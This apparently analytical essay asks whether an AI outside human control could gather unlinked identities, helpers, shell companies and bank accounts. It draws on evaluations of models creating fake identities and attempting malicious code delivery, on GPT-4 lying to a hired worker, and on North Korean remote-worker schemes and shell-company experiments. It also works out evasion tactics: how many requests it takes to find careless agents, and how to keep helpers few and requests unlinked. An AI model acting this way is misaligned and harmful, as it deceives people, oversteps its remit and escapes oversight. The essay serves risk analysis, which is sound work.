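Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it complete its task. For example, it sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were simulated, although it had been in use since June 2026. All the clearly invalid arguments they catalogued supported the view that the maintainer was not real. If they are right, the model's uncertainty excuses its actions less than it first seemed to, because resolving it made little difference to what the model did. One weakness of the experiment is that the people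 in it were simulated, so a model that suspected this would have been correct.

The researchers also placed eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios and recorded how far each went towards attacking an outsider's software. Creating a fake identity was the third of five stages, after investigating the outsider and developing an attack. Mythos 5 reached the last stage, attempting to deliver malicious code, in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. None of the others exceeded 8%, and two never reached it. Since an agent normally needs an account before it can submit anything, the models probably created fake identities at least as often as they reached the last stage. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 created one in 27% of runs but reached the last stage in 8%, perhaps because most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

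Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 rarely or never attempted delivery. But they recognised much more often that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as intended), so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had only noticed the test. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra may have behaved worse than it would have in the real world, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

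In the scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had behaved worst, Souly and colleagues found that it took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. Adding one line to its instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, reduced this to 4 of 49. Such an instruction is useful for an AI that oversteps while trying to do its job. There is less reason to expect it to restrain an AI pursuing a hidden aim, which would already know that its operators disapproved.

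### Free accounts and verified accounts

The accounts that the agents opened in July were all of types that are usually free. iTnews reports that GPT-5.6 Sol opened GitHub and email accounts, registered with six providers of networking services, and passed four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Such services typically try to confirm that an applicant is human but don't check the applicant's identity.

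Many agents in the simulations could not even open an account. Souly and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra's runs often ended with the agent trying and failing repeatedly. These failures are probably weak evidence of how agents would do on real websites, because an AI system simulated the website and sometimes made mistakes. The July agents did open real accounts, but one alert reader was enough to expose the people they had invented.

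To open a verified account, an applicant has to pass know-your-customer (KYC) or similar checks, typically with an identity document and often a live image of their face. These checks make verified accounts harder to get. They also make them easier to link than free accounts, which may have nothing in common. Twenty verified accounts opened with one passport, for example, all share its number. Keeping the accounts unlinked requires a new forgery or another willing person for each one.

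Researchers had considered this obstacle before agents could do much to try to overcome it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes in 2024. They examined whether AI systems outside human control could sustain themselves by making money, buying computing power and running more copies of themselves, and found no decisive barrier. They estimated that capturing 5% of the proceeds of one common kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They recognised that an AI is not a legal entity and might have trouble buying specialised chips, but thought it could probably get past basic customer checks through shell companies. They based this judgement on published figures and conversations with experts, and did not test it on an agent.

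The following year, the UK institute tested parts of the idea in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), which divided self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing the copy on new computers and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. Models could rent computing power from cloud providers but struggled to pass KYC checks. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

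That result is now badly out of date as a measure of what AI can do. An agent that struggled to pass an identity check in 2025 may have lacked skill, and later models are far more skilled. But a more skilled agent still needs a forgery or a helper to pass. Neither the July incident nor the simulated attacks that followed it tested whether newer agents can pass such a check, because nothing the agents were trying to do required a verified account.

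For some purposes, an AI could also avoid being verified itself, by holding cryptocurrency in a wallet without a bank's approval or by paying a person to pass a check in its place. In the laboratory example, an AI with the abilities seen in July could probably have set up the wallet and written to the contractor without help, but the company and its bank account would probably have been much harder to get.

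## North Korean remote workers: borrowed identities, front companies and hired helpers

North Korea already uses hired helpers to get the company names and bank accounts that an AI would find hard to get. Its government has skilled people take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names to earn foreign currency despite sanctions. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public warning, puts the number of these workers in the thousands and estimates that the government receives 85–90% of what they earn. The US Treasury put the schemes' revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

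North Korea's remote worker scheme is the closest human parallel to one AI with many identities, although treating North Korea as a single actor is a simplification. The FBI describes dozens of teams. Nisos, a company that investigates hiring fraud, studied one of them in *People, Process, Personas* and found an administrator, a manager and team leads in charge of 22 workers. The state sets the goal and takes most of the money, while each team chooses its own jobs and false names. An investigator can therefore link two fake employees to North Korea without linking them to the same team.

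### Who does what

A worker applies for a remote job under someone else's name and passes the interview. The employer ships a laptop to an address in the United States, where a facilitator connects it to the internet. The worker then controls the laptop from abroad. The wages go into an account that the team or a facilitator controls, and then out of the country. One person may fill several of the roles below.

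| Role | What the person does | What the employer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Applies, attends interviews and does the job | A remote employee with a plausible name and CV |
| Identity broker | Sells or rents out stolen names, documents and accounts | Identity documents with a real person's details |
| Host | Keeps the laptop at home, connected for remote control | A laptop that is online at a US address |
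| Company owner | Sets up a company that vouches for workers or receives their pay | A contractor with a website |
| Money mover | Passes the wages on | An ordinary account to pay into |

Each employer sees one employee, one delivery address and one account. It can't tell from its own records that the same house holds laptops from a dozen other companies, which is why such a "laptop farm" can run for years.

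The workers in the team that Nisos studied gave employers references for one another under their false names. In a 2025 case, the Justice Department alleged that a Serbian company hired a "Peter Xiao" on the recommendation of its employee "Bryan Cho", and that both were North Koreans. The July agent used the same method when its second account praised the work of its first.

The team made up for a low success rate by sending many applications. Between December 2024 and September 2025 it submitted at least 166,893 applications and received at least 76 job offers, or about one for every 2,200 applications. Each worker ran one to four false identities.

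### The court record

The Wang case shows that such a scheme needs few facilitators. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and their partners used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to place workers at more than 100 US companies. The scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and brought North Korea more than $5 million. Kejia Wang managed the American side and supervised at least five hosts, who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. He had travelled to China twice to meet the scheme's overseas members, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean.

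The two men also set up at least three shell companies to serve as fronts. None had employees or operations, but each had a website that made it look like a genuine business employing the workers. The companies' accounts took in millions of dollars from employers. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced that a federal judge had sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months. Six facilitators in the United States had shared nearly $700,000. Eight other defendants, charged in June 2025, were still at large.

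Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, was mainly an identity broker. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income* says he ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities, and paid people in three states to host computers. He managed as many as 871 identities, and his clients got work at 40 US companies. There were probably far more identities than employers because his clients used the identities on freelance platforms, where accounts are free and most bids fail. He also gave clients access to money transfer services, so they didn't have to open a US bank account in person. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison.

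The largest recent operation took place in Texas. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports that federal agents searched more than 40 homes and seized 187 laptops and other devices between 21 and 25 September 2026. An FBI official quoted in North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) said that each laptop potentially represents one company that hired a North Korean. The number of companies is probably below 187 because that total includes devices for controlling the laptops.

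The Justice Department (2026) announced the raids in October, along with an indictment in Ohio and two arrests. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that the indictment concerns jobs at more than 70 companies and about $3 million in pay. The indictment alleges that one Ohio man, whom prosecutors have not charged, kept about two dozen company laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names. No court has tested these claims, and the department did not tell Greig whether the arrests were connected to the Texas raids.

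The FBI says teams now use more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that one raid does less damage. The seizures fit this. In October 2024, agents in the Wang case recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-control devices from eight locations, or about nine per location. In June 2025, the FBI took about 137 laptops from 21 premises, an average of six to seven at each. The Texas raids yielded fewer than five devices per home. Some counts include only laptops, so they are not strictly comparable, but the decline is probably real.

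Hosts are also cheap to hire. CyberScoop's *DOJ lauds series of gains against North Korean IT worker scheme* describes three men who lent their identities and hosted laptops for jobs that paid about $1.28 million in salary. One, a serving soldier, received about $51,000, and the other two received about $3,500 and $4,500. The soldier and one of the others also took drug tests in the workers' place. The penalties can be heavy by comparison. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* reports that two other hosts were each sentenced to 18 months in prison.

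### How investigators found the links

A host's home brings together devices and false identities that are otherwise scattered among many employers. In June 2025, a supposed AI architect from Florida applied to work at Nisos. According to *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026), the interviewers invented a hurricane and asked how it had affected the applicant's home, and the applicant reported light rain and wind. Nisos then shipped a specially prepared laptop to the address the applicant had given, and its camera showed a closet stacked with computers. The network had roughly 40 devices, about 20 of them in active use, which served several false identities at different companies.

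Until the laptop arrived, Nisos knew no more than any other employer would. Police who search such a house can learn even more, because the company that owns each machine can look up which employee it was meant for.

But a shared host does not prove that one worker is behind several identities, because a host can serve several teams. Likewise, companies that share a formation agent's address can have different owners. CyberScoop reports that in late 2023 Didenko, at a customer's request, sent a computer to a laptop farm in Arizona that Christina Chapman ran as a separate operation. The delivery connected the two networks. US authorities arrested Chapman in May 2024, seized Didenko's website the same month and redirected its visitors to the FBI. Polish police later arrested Didenko. Chapman was sentenced to 102 months in prison.

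Freelance platforms have a different advantage because they can compare all their own accounts. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued jointly, lists signs to look for. Several accounts may share an identity document or an internet address, or the name on an account may differ from the name on the payment account. Frequent changes of contact and bank details are another sign. According to the FBI's October warning, platforms keep banning the workers' accounts, so the workers go through addresses and bank accounts unusually fast as they replace them.

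Payment routes can connect workers at unrelated employers. In the Wang case, each employer saw only its own payments to a small IT company. The bank that held the company's account could see payments from many employers, although a genuine staffing agency's account would look much the same. Seizing accounts late recovers little money. The 29 accounts that US authorities seized in the case in June 2025 held only tens of thousands of dollars, because the rest had already been transferred. Tracing money after that point often means tracing cryptocurrency.

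Finally, people inside the scheme can explain it to investigators. Kejia Wang had agreed to plead guilty by the time the Justice Department announced charges against Zhenxing Wang and eight others in June 2025. Whatever he told investigators, a manager in his position knew the hosts, the shell companies and some of the people abroad, and could have linked records that matching software would not have connected.

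### What Huntress found in 2026

Sometimes one employer's files are enough to link two false employees. Huntress, a security company that monitors its clients' computers, identified five people in 2026 as likely North Korean workers and describes them in *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*. Three of them worked for an Australian health care organisation, which contacted Huntress in February because it suspected that they were North Koreans posing as Chinese.

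Huntress studied six months of the organisation's logs. All three employees signed in through the same services that hide a user's location, including one that North Korean workers are known to favour. Less than half of their activity fell within expected business hours, and it peaked at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in North Korea. That hour also falls within the working day in Australia and China, as Huntress acknowledges, so the timing was weak evidence of where the employees were.

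The employees' identity documents were much more revealing. Two of them had stored photographs of a passport, an identity card and an electricity bill in their work accounts. Both passports came from Shenzhen and had issue dates one day apart. The same police station had issued both identity cards, with the same validity period, and the two employees supposedly lived on the same street. Both electricity bills contained the words "dlutter" and "hassic", apparently from a template that had once read "clutter" and "hassle". Someone had photographed the two passports eight minutes apart, at the same angle and with the same model of iPhone. The phone's clock was set three hours ahead of UTC, while China is eight hours ahead.

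The matching phone, angle and clock setting count as a single piece of evidence, because one person photographing both sets of documents in one sitting would produce all three. The strongest match is the damage to the identity cards, which was the same in both photographs of the backs. Both employees had apparently submitted a picture of the same card, and unlike a matching phone, that would not happen by chance between two honest strangers.

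Huntress concluded that one person had made both sets of documents, but that person could have been a broker with two unrelated customers. The shared employer and sign-in services make a single team more likely.

In August, a financial company called in the security firm Huntress after another vendor warned it about a new employee. Records from the employee's laptop showed that it had joined a home network and that, a few hours later, someone had connected a device for controlling a computer over the internet. Within days, someone also connected a device that can make any video look like a webcam feed. The employee's photograph was an altered copy of one from a stranger's GitHub profile.

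Huntress then searched its other clients' computers for the same combination of devices and found one more suspected worker, who had started 13 days earlier at an unrelated organisation. The details on that employee's identity documents were genuine, but they matched those of someone whose police photograph, available online, showed a different face. Huntress could make this discovery because it monitored both employers, neither of which could have made it alone. Still, it found only one of the five workers by searching. In the other four cases, someone was already suspicious. Otto reports that CrowdStrike, a larger security company, has seen workers reuse the same disguised device in several jobs since May 2026, which creates a similar opportunity to compare devices across employers.

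Searches like this can easily flag innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100,000 remote employees are North Korean, and that 80% of them use a disguised connection, compared with 2% of everyone else. A search for that sign alone would flag 40 North Koreans and about 2,000 others. If a second sign were as common as the first in each group and independent of it, requiring both would leave 32 North Koreans and about 40 others. Real signs are seldom independent, since someone who travels a lot may both use a VPN and work odd hours. The FBI advises companies to look for combinations of behaviour that are "innocuous individually", and warns that aggressive screening would harm legitimate employees.

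### What an AI would change

An AI would not need a worker behind each identity, and North Korean workers already rely on AI for much of the pretence. Recorded Future, a company that tracks such groups, describes at least 22 false identities in *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*. Workers had set up a separate ChatGPT assistant for many of these identities, which answered in character and kept the life story consistent. In recorded interviews, workers pasted the interviewer's questions into ChatGPT and read out the replies, sometimes word for word even when the replies were wrong.

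Most of the workers' difficulties came from human limits and habits. One attended a job interview as "Michael Brown" while signed in to the email and chat of "Patrick", who already had a job at an AI company. Interviews for one identity overlapped with meetings for another, and managers complained about absences. Some workers had passwords that spelled Korean words when typed on a Korean keyboard, and some looked up the time in Pyongyang. An AI could attend overlapping interviews and meetings, and work whatever hours suited each identity. It would have no native keyboard to give it away, but the company running the model might have a log of everything it did.

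The FBI says that North Korean teams increasingly get a job and then pay freelancers, usually in South Asia or West Africa, a fraction of the salary to do it. Other teams pay freelancers to send applications or attend interviews. A team that does this coordinates between an employer and a hired worker, as an AI would if it used people for tasks it could not do.

An AI would still need someone to receive a parcel, give a urine sample or have their fingerprints taken. It might need only a few people. In the Wang case, six facilitators were enough for more than 100 companies, or about 17 each. But with so few people involved, a single arrest could expose a great deal.

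Many helpers could not identify who they are really working for even if they wanted to. The FBI says that North Koreans look for Americans under financial stress, who may do as asked without question, and commonly claim to be Chinese or to be Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. Recorded Future found a message in which an operator told freelancers that his or her account had been suspended and offered 10% of the earnings for the use of theirs. Someone who accepts has reason to suspect something improper, but not that North Korea is involved. An AI could tell similar stories, and a helper who went to the police could give them only messages, payment records and a false name.

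Even so, exposure would probably hurt a secretive AI more than it hurts North Korea. Suppose someone needs 40 laptops hosted, and each host has an independent 5% chance of being exposed in a year. With two hosts keeping 20 laptops each, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 10%. With 20 hosts keeping two each, it is about 64%. The average loss is two laptops a year in both cases. North Korea, whose scheme is public knowledge, sensibly prefers steady small losses to a rare large one. An AI whose plan depends on nobody knowing it exists might be better off with very few helpers, though this would limit how much it could do that requires people.

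North Korea also controls people in ways that an AI would find harder to copy. Kejia Wang met his contacts in person. When workers lose their jobs or accounts, some threaten violence to get paid, and the FBI reports that they have sent paid helpers to intimidate companies and laptop hosts face to face. An AI could write a threat, but it would have to recruit someone else to carry it out, which would add another potential witness. It also could not meet a nervous host in person. Still, many of North Korea's helpers seem to have been recruited entirely online, for small sums, so a personal bond is evidently not essential.

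### When AI systems hire people

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. According to OpenAI's system card, a report on the model's risks, GPT-4 asked a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The worker jokingly asked whether the client was a robot. GPT-4, which the testers had told to reason aloud, reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It falsely replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker then supplied the answer.

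The test is weaker evidence about whether the model could have managed a helper by itself, because researchers from the team that later became METR carried out its actions on the web. The model was also following their instructions and had no aim of its own to hide. Much of that limitation no longer applies to models that can open accounts and write to strangers without such help, as the July 2026 agents did.

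In early 2026, a marketplace opened where AI agents can book people for errands and other physical tasks. People who sign up know that the client may be software, so the agent doesn't need to pass as human. They still don't necessarily know who runs the agent, whether other people are working on the same project, or what the errand is for. They also wouldn't find it odd if a client never wanted to meet.

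How much a helper might notice depends on the job. A laptop host can do the job without understanding any of it. In the laboratory example, the contractor handles the supplies, follows a procedure and sees the results, so a skilled contractor may well work out what the work is for. The AI could split the work among several contractors so that each saw less, but it would have more people to pay, more deliveries to arrange and a greater chance that one of them would ask a colleague about a strange client.

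## An experiment in buying untraceable shell companies

An AI might not need a helper to get a company. Formation agents often deal with customers they never meet, and some do not ask who the customer is. A large experiment in 2011–12, repeated in 2020–21, measured how often agents don't ask.

### Formation agents as gatekeepers

A formation agent files the paperwork, pays the government's fee and may supply a nominee director. Findley, Nielson and Sharman report in *Global Shell Games* that the service usually costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days. More than 180 countries have committed to FATF's standards, which require that authorities be able to find out who really owns any company.

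Findley and his colleagues argued that, in practice, only formation agents could make it possible to trace a company to its real owner. Police powers stop at the border, and most company registers at the time recorded only the legal owner, who could be a nominee. (Several governments have since built registers of beneficial owners, which the next section covers.) If the agent never asked for a passport, a court can't later order it to hand over a copy. One agent told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

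### How the experiment worked

The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 email requests to 3,773 formation agents in 182 countries. They found the agents mainly through web searches, and nearly half were in the United States. In each email, the consultant asked, as an honest one might, for a company that would limit liability, reduce taxes and keep the business confidential, and also asked the price and which identity documents the agent required.

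The researchers then varied the email. In the placebo version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions kept the low-risk consultant but mentioned the international rules, warned of penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions to agents at random, so the groups of agents were alike on average, and any difference in their replies too large to be luck must have come from the email.

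Two people separately classified each reply. An agent was compliant if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo ID, partially compliant if it asked for weaker identification such as a plain scan, and non-compliant if it asked for no ID. The other outcomes were refusal and no response. A certified copy would be the hardest of these for an AI to supply, while a plain scan would be easier to fake.

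### Three percentages for one result

The best-known results are that agents did not ask for proper identification in 48% of replies, and asked for none at all in 22%. Replies include refusals. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives the underlying counts for a slightly smaller total of 7,146 requests. The table uses these counts to show each outcome as a share of all requests, of replies, and of offers (replies from agents willing to sell).

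| Outcome | Number | Of all requests | Of replies | Of offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity documents | 616 | 9% | 22% | 30% |
| Uncertified identification | about 725 | 10% | 26% | 36% |
| Certified photo identification | about 690 | 10% | 25% | 34% |
| Refusal | 747 | 10% | 27% | – |
| No reply | 4,365 | 61% | – | – |

Among agents willing to sell, three in ten asked for no identification and only about a third asked for a certified document. The share of all requests that led to an offer without identification is much lower, but it is the right figure for estimating how many emails a customer would have to send.

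Whether rates are calculated from replies or from all requests matters most for the United States. Findley and colleagues ran a separate experiment on 1,722 US agents, who ignored 77% of requests, compared with 49% in the international sample. Of the US agents who replied, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% internationally. As a share of all requests, the figures are nearly equal, at 9.2% and 8.4%. Only ten US agents asked for certified identification.

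### How agents responded to warning signs

FATF expects agents to take a "risk-based approach", which means checking riskier customers more closely. The international results show little sign that agents do this. The last column, calculated from the published counts, covers only agents who replied.

| Email | Requests | No documents asked | Certified ID asked | No reply | Certified ID, of replies |
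|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% | 37% |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% | 32% |
| Extra payment offered | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% | 28% |

A customer who looked corrupt was just as likely as the placebo customer to get an offer with no questions asked. Signs of terrorist financing reduced the chance by more than a third. The researchers were especially worried that agents demanded certified documents less often from the corrupt-looking customer. That is true as a share of all requests, but the rates were almost identical among agents who replied. The difference apparently arose because some agents were wary of him and didn't reply.

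The offer of extra money had a weaker effect than the researchers' summary suggests. It reduced the share of agents who asked for certified identification by more than chance would easily explain. The share who asked for no identification also fell, though that drop could be due to chance. So the offer made strict checks less common without making anonymous companies easier to get.

Telling agents about the rules made no clear difference, so ignorance of them was probably not the main problem. But in the United States, the share of requests that led to an offer without documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6% when the customer wrote that the tax authority enforced the rules.

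### Tax havens checked more than rich countries

Findley and colleagues calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 8 agents in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens to get one offer that didn't require identity documents. In Jersey and the Cayman Islands, no agent made such an offer. Because poorer countries did better than rich ones, the researchers concluded that cost does not stop rich countries from enforcing the rules.

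The size of the gap between tax havens and other countries again depends on whether it is measured as a share of replies or of all requests. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed the low-risk customers' requests to 1,639 agents. Agents asked for less than certified identification in 36% of replies from tax havens, 51% from OECD countries (a group of mostly rich states) and 56% from developing countries. As shares of all requests, the figures were 24%, 27% and 25%. The gap nearly disappears because agents in tax havens answered two-thirds of their emails, while those in developing countries answered fewer than half. Tax havens did best on both measures, but OECD countries did better than developing countries as a share of replies and slightly worse as a share of all requests.

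Allred and colleagues had expected tax havens to do well, because their economies rely on forming companies and being blacklisted by FATF could ruin that business. Rich countries face less pressure. FATF's grade for how well a country makes owners traceable explained less than 4% of the variation in how that country's agents behaved.

An index of legal rules by Haberly and others did somewhat better. It scores the laws of 61 countries and territories on matters such as customer checks and owner registration. Findley and colleagues compared the 2010 scores with the first round's results and found that the laws explained about 17% of the variation in agents' compliance. They call this relatively strong, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The United States stood out because its laws were far better than its agents' compliance.

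Haberly, Shipley and Barrington (2023), in *Corruption, shell companies and financial secrecy*, found that this gap was widest in OECD countries. It was narrowest in places the OECD had listed as uncooperative in 2000, which suggests that public shaming had worked. They add that many of the same places have kept strict banking secrecy and severely limit who may see ownership data. An agent in a tax haven may therefore have a copy of the owner's passport that a foreign investigator never sees.

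### The repeat in 2020–21

The second round of the experiment included just over 5,400 requests. The share that led to an offer without documents rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that met a demand for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The share that got no reply hardly changed. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, but among agents willing to sell, the share asking for no documents also rose, from about 30% to 40%.

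This may not mean agents had become more careless. The researchers had searched more thoroughly the second time and found a different set of agents, and some of the earlier ones had closed. Findley and colleagues say the differences may be too small to mean much. But governments had tightened their ownership laws during the decade, and the experiment found no improvement. The new ownership registers could not have raised the scores by themselves, because the researchers counted demands for identity documents, which the registers did not require.

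At the time, Haberly's index ran only to 2015, so it could not show whether the countries that had changed their laws most recently had also changed their practice. Haberly, Gullo and colleagues (2024) have since extended it to 2020 and to 70 countries and territories, which allows a closer comparison.

### From an offer to a working company

The researchers bought no companies in the first round, because signing documents under an invented name would have been a crime. So the experiment can't rule out that some agents would have asked for a passport before completing the sale, though Allred and colleagues doubt that many would have. In an earlier study, one of them had gone through the process with 45 agents up to the final step, and none changed its requirements along the way. He formed three companies in his own name, so that study does not show that an invented person could have completed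 the purchase.

The agents who didn't reply are harder to interpret, since ignoring a suspicious customer is also a way of turning him down. To test this, the researchers wrote to each of them again under a new name, asking only whether the firm was still in business and taking customers. More than 90% ignored that message too, so most of the silence probably wasn't a response to risk. Some of it was, though, since the terrorism email went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the placebo, and only the content of the email can explain a difference that large.

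A more serious limit is that a company without a bank account can sign a contract but will struggle to receive a payment or pay an ordinary supplier. In *Banking bad?* (2024), a follow-up experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. Banks barely distinguished between risky and harmless customers, or between large and small ones. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that the researchers used 12 companies and approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries. About a third of the replies that requested documents did not specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's papers would have been enough.

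These were first replies to an email, and a bank may ask for much more before it opens an account, as the later section on bank checks describes. An AI would probably find it easier to get a company than a bank account.

### Why a patient applicant can beat a good average

Average compliance shows how agents usually behave, but an applicant who fails with nine agents and succeeds with the tenth still gets a company. The average therefore doesn't measure how well agents keep out someone who can keep asking.

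Let p be the chance that a request reaches an agent who offers a company without checking. If the applicant picks agents at random and their answers are independent, the chance of at least one such offer in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the 2020–21 rate, p is 0.1, so ten requests give a 65% chance, 29 give 95% and 50 give 99.5%. If agents became ten times as careful and p fell to 0.01, an applicant would need 299 requests for the same 95% chance. Writing that many emails and keeping track of the replies might discourage a person, but an AI could do it with very little effort.

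The formula does not hold everywhere. An applicant who insisted on a Jersey company might never succeed, however many agents they asked. But a hidden author can often use a company from almost anywhere, and one who knows which agents don't check can do much better than picking at random. The system's protection depends on how few careless agents remain and how hard they are to find, and high average compliance can hide a handful of them.

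An AI that found one careless agent could order more companies from it, but that firm's files would then contain all the orders. To keep the records of 20 companies separate, the AI would need 20 different careless agents, which would take about 200 requests on average when p is 0.1.

So many requests could attract attention if agents shared reports of odd customers. If each agent had a 5% chance of reporting a request to a common body, 29 requests would lead to one or two reports on average, and 299 would lead to about 15. Stricter checks could therefore help even when they don't stop an applicant, because the applicant would have to approach more agents who might report the request.

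Allred and colleagues say they wrote 33 versions of their email because identical wording would have been much easier to detect if agents had forwarded the messages to one another. They also waited at least three months before approaching the same agent again. Some recipients suspected a scam anyway, and a few threatened to go to the police.

But 15 reports are useful only if someone realises they concern the same applicant. A language model could write every request from scratch, with a different name and story, much more easily than the researchers produced their 33 versions. Whoever collected the reports would then have to match records with little visibly in common, and most would contain no payment or identity document, because the applicant had moved on as soon as the agent asked for one.

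## Company ownership registers in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Careless formation agents would matter less if governments recorded who owns each company. An investigator could look up a suspicious company's beneficial owner and then every other company that person owns. An owner's name, if reliable, would be much stronger evidence that companies are linked than a shared address or telephone number. The United States, Britain and the European Union have all built registers for this purpose, but the American one now covers very few companies.

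| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be named | Foreign owners of foreign companies that register to do business in a US state | Anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, or other control | Anyone with 25% or more, or other control (common rule from July 2027) |
| Who checks | Nobody | Companies House checks that the people named are real | National registers, to varying degrees |
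| Who may search | A few federal agencies | Anyone | Authorities, banks and similar firms, and people with a legitimate interest |
| Can one owner's companies be listed together? | Only the few still covered | Partly | More easily within one country than across borders |

### The American register

The Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto. It required the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) to build a national register of beneficial owners. The law covered about 32 million companies when reporting began in January 2024, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Each company had to name everyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised "substantial control" over it.

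The system included a good tool for linking companies, the FinCEN identifier. PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings* describes it as a number that a person could request, limited to one per person. Two companies that reported the same number were therefore naming the same person, even if they spelled the name differently. But the identifier was optional, and people trying to hide their ownership had no reason to request one.

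Companies that existed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file. Four weeks before that deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide, and another did so in January. Both orders had been lifted by 18 February 2025, but by then a new administration was in office. On 2 March the Treasury said it would not enforce the Act against American companies, and on 26 March FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted them on an interim basis. According to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the exemption covered more than 99% of the companies previously required to report. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

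A foreign company that registers to do business in a US state must still name its foreign owners, though not its American ones. FinCEN expects about 11,700 companies a year to file. A company counts as foreign if it was formed under another country's law, whoever owns it. If someone in another country forms a company in Delaware, it counts as domestic and doesn't have to name anyone. So someone abroad who wanted to stay off the register would do better to form an American company than to register a foreign one in the United States.

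FinCEN also plans to delete most of what it has already collected. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), a blog post that quotes the official documents at length, reports that American companies had filed about 15 million reports before the interim exemption. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the deletion will cover anyone FinCEN reasonably believes is a US person, for example because the record is linked to a US passport or driver's licence. FinCEN intends to carry out a single deletion, which will not include filings made after 10 February 2027.

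The National Archives must first approve the disposal of the records. Its public consultation closed on 30 November 2026, and Pycraft found no decision. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun deleting data.

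The exemption keeps the government from collecting ownership records for new companies, and the deletion would remove records it already has for older ones. Pfitzmann and Hansen's principle that unlinkability can only decrease over time assumes that the observer keeps all the information it has gathered. A filing from 2024 might show that two companies once had the same owner, even if each has since acquired a different nominee. FinCEN itself argued in 2022 that information collected when a company is formed gives additional insight into its original owners.

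### Burden, privacy and the effect on banks

The Treasury made the exemption mainly to reduce the burden on small businesses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026), called the reporting requirement burdensome for "millions of law-abiding business owners". FinCEN had estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend 90 minutes and about $82 on its first report, while one with a complex structure might spend nearly 11 hours and $2,600. These sums are modest for most companies, but FinCEN expects the exemption to save about $9 billion a year in total.

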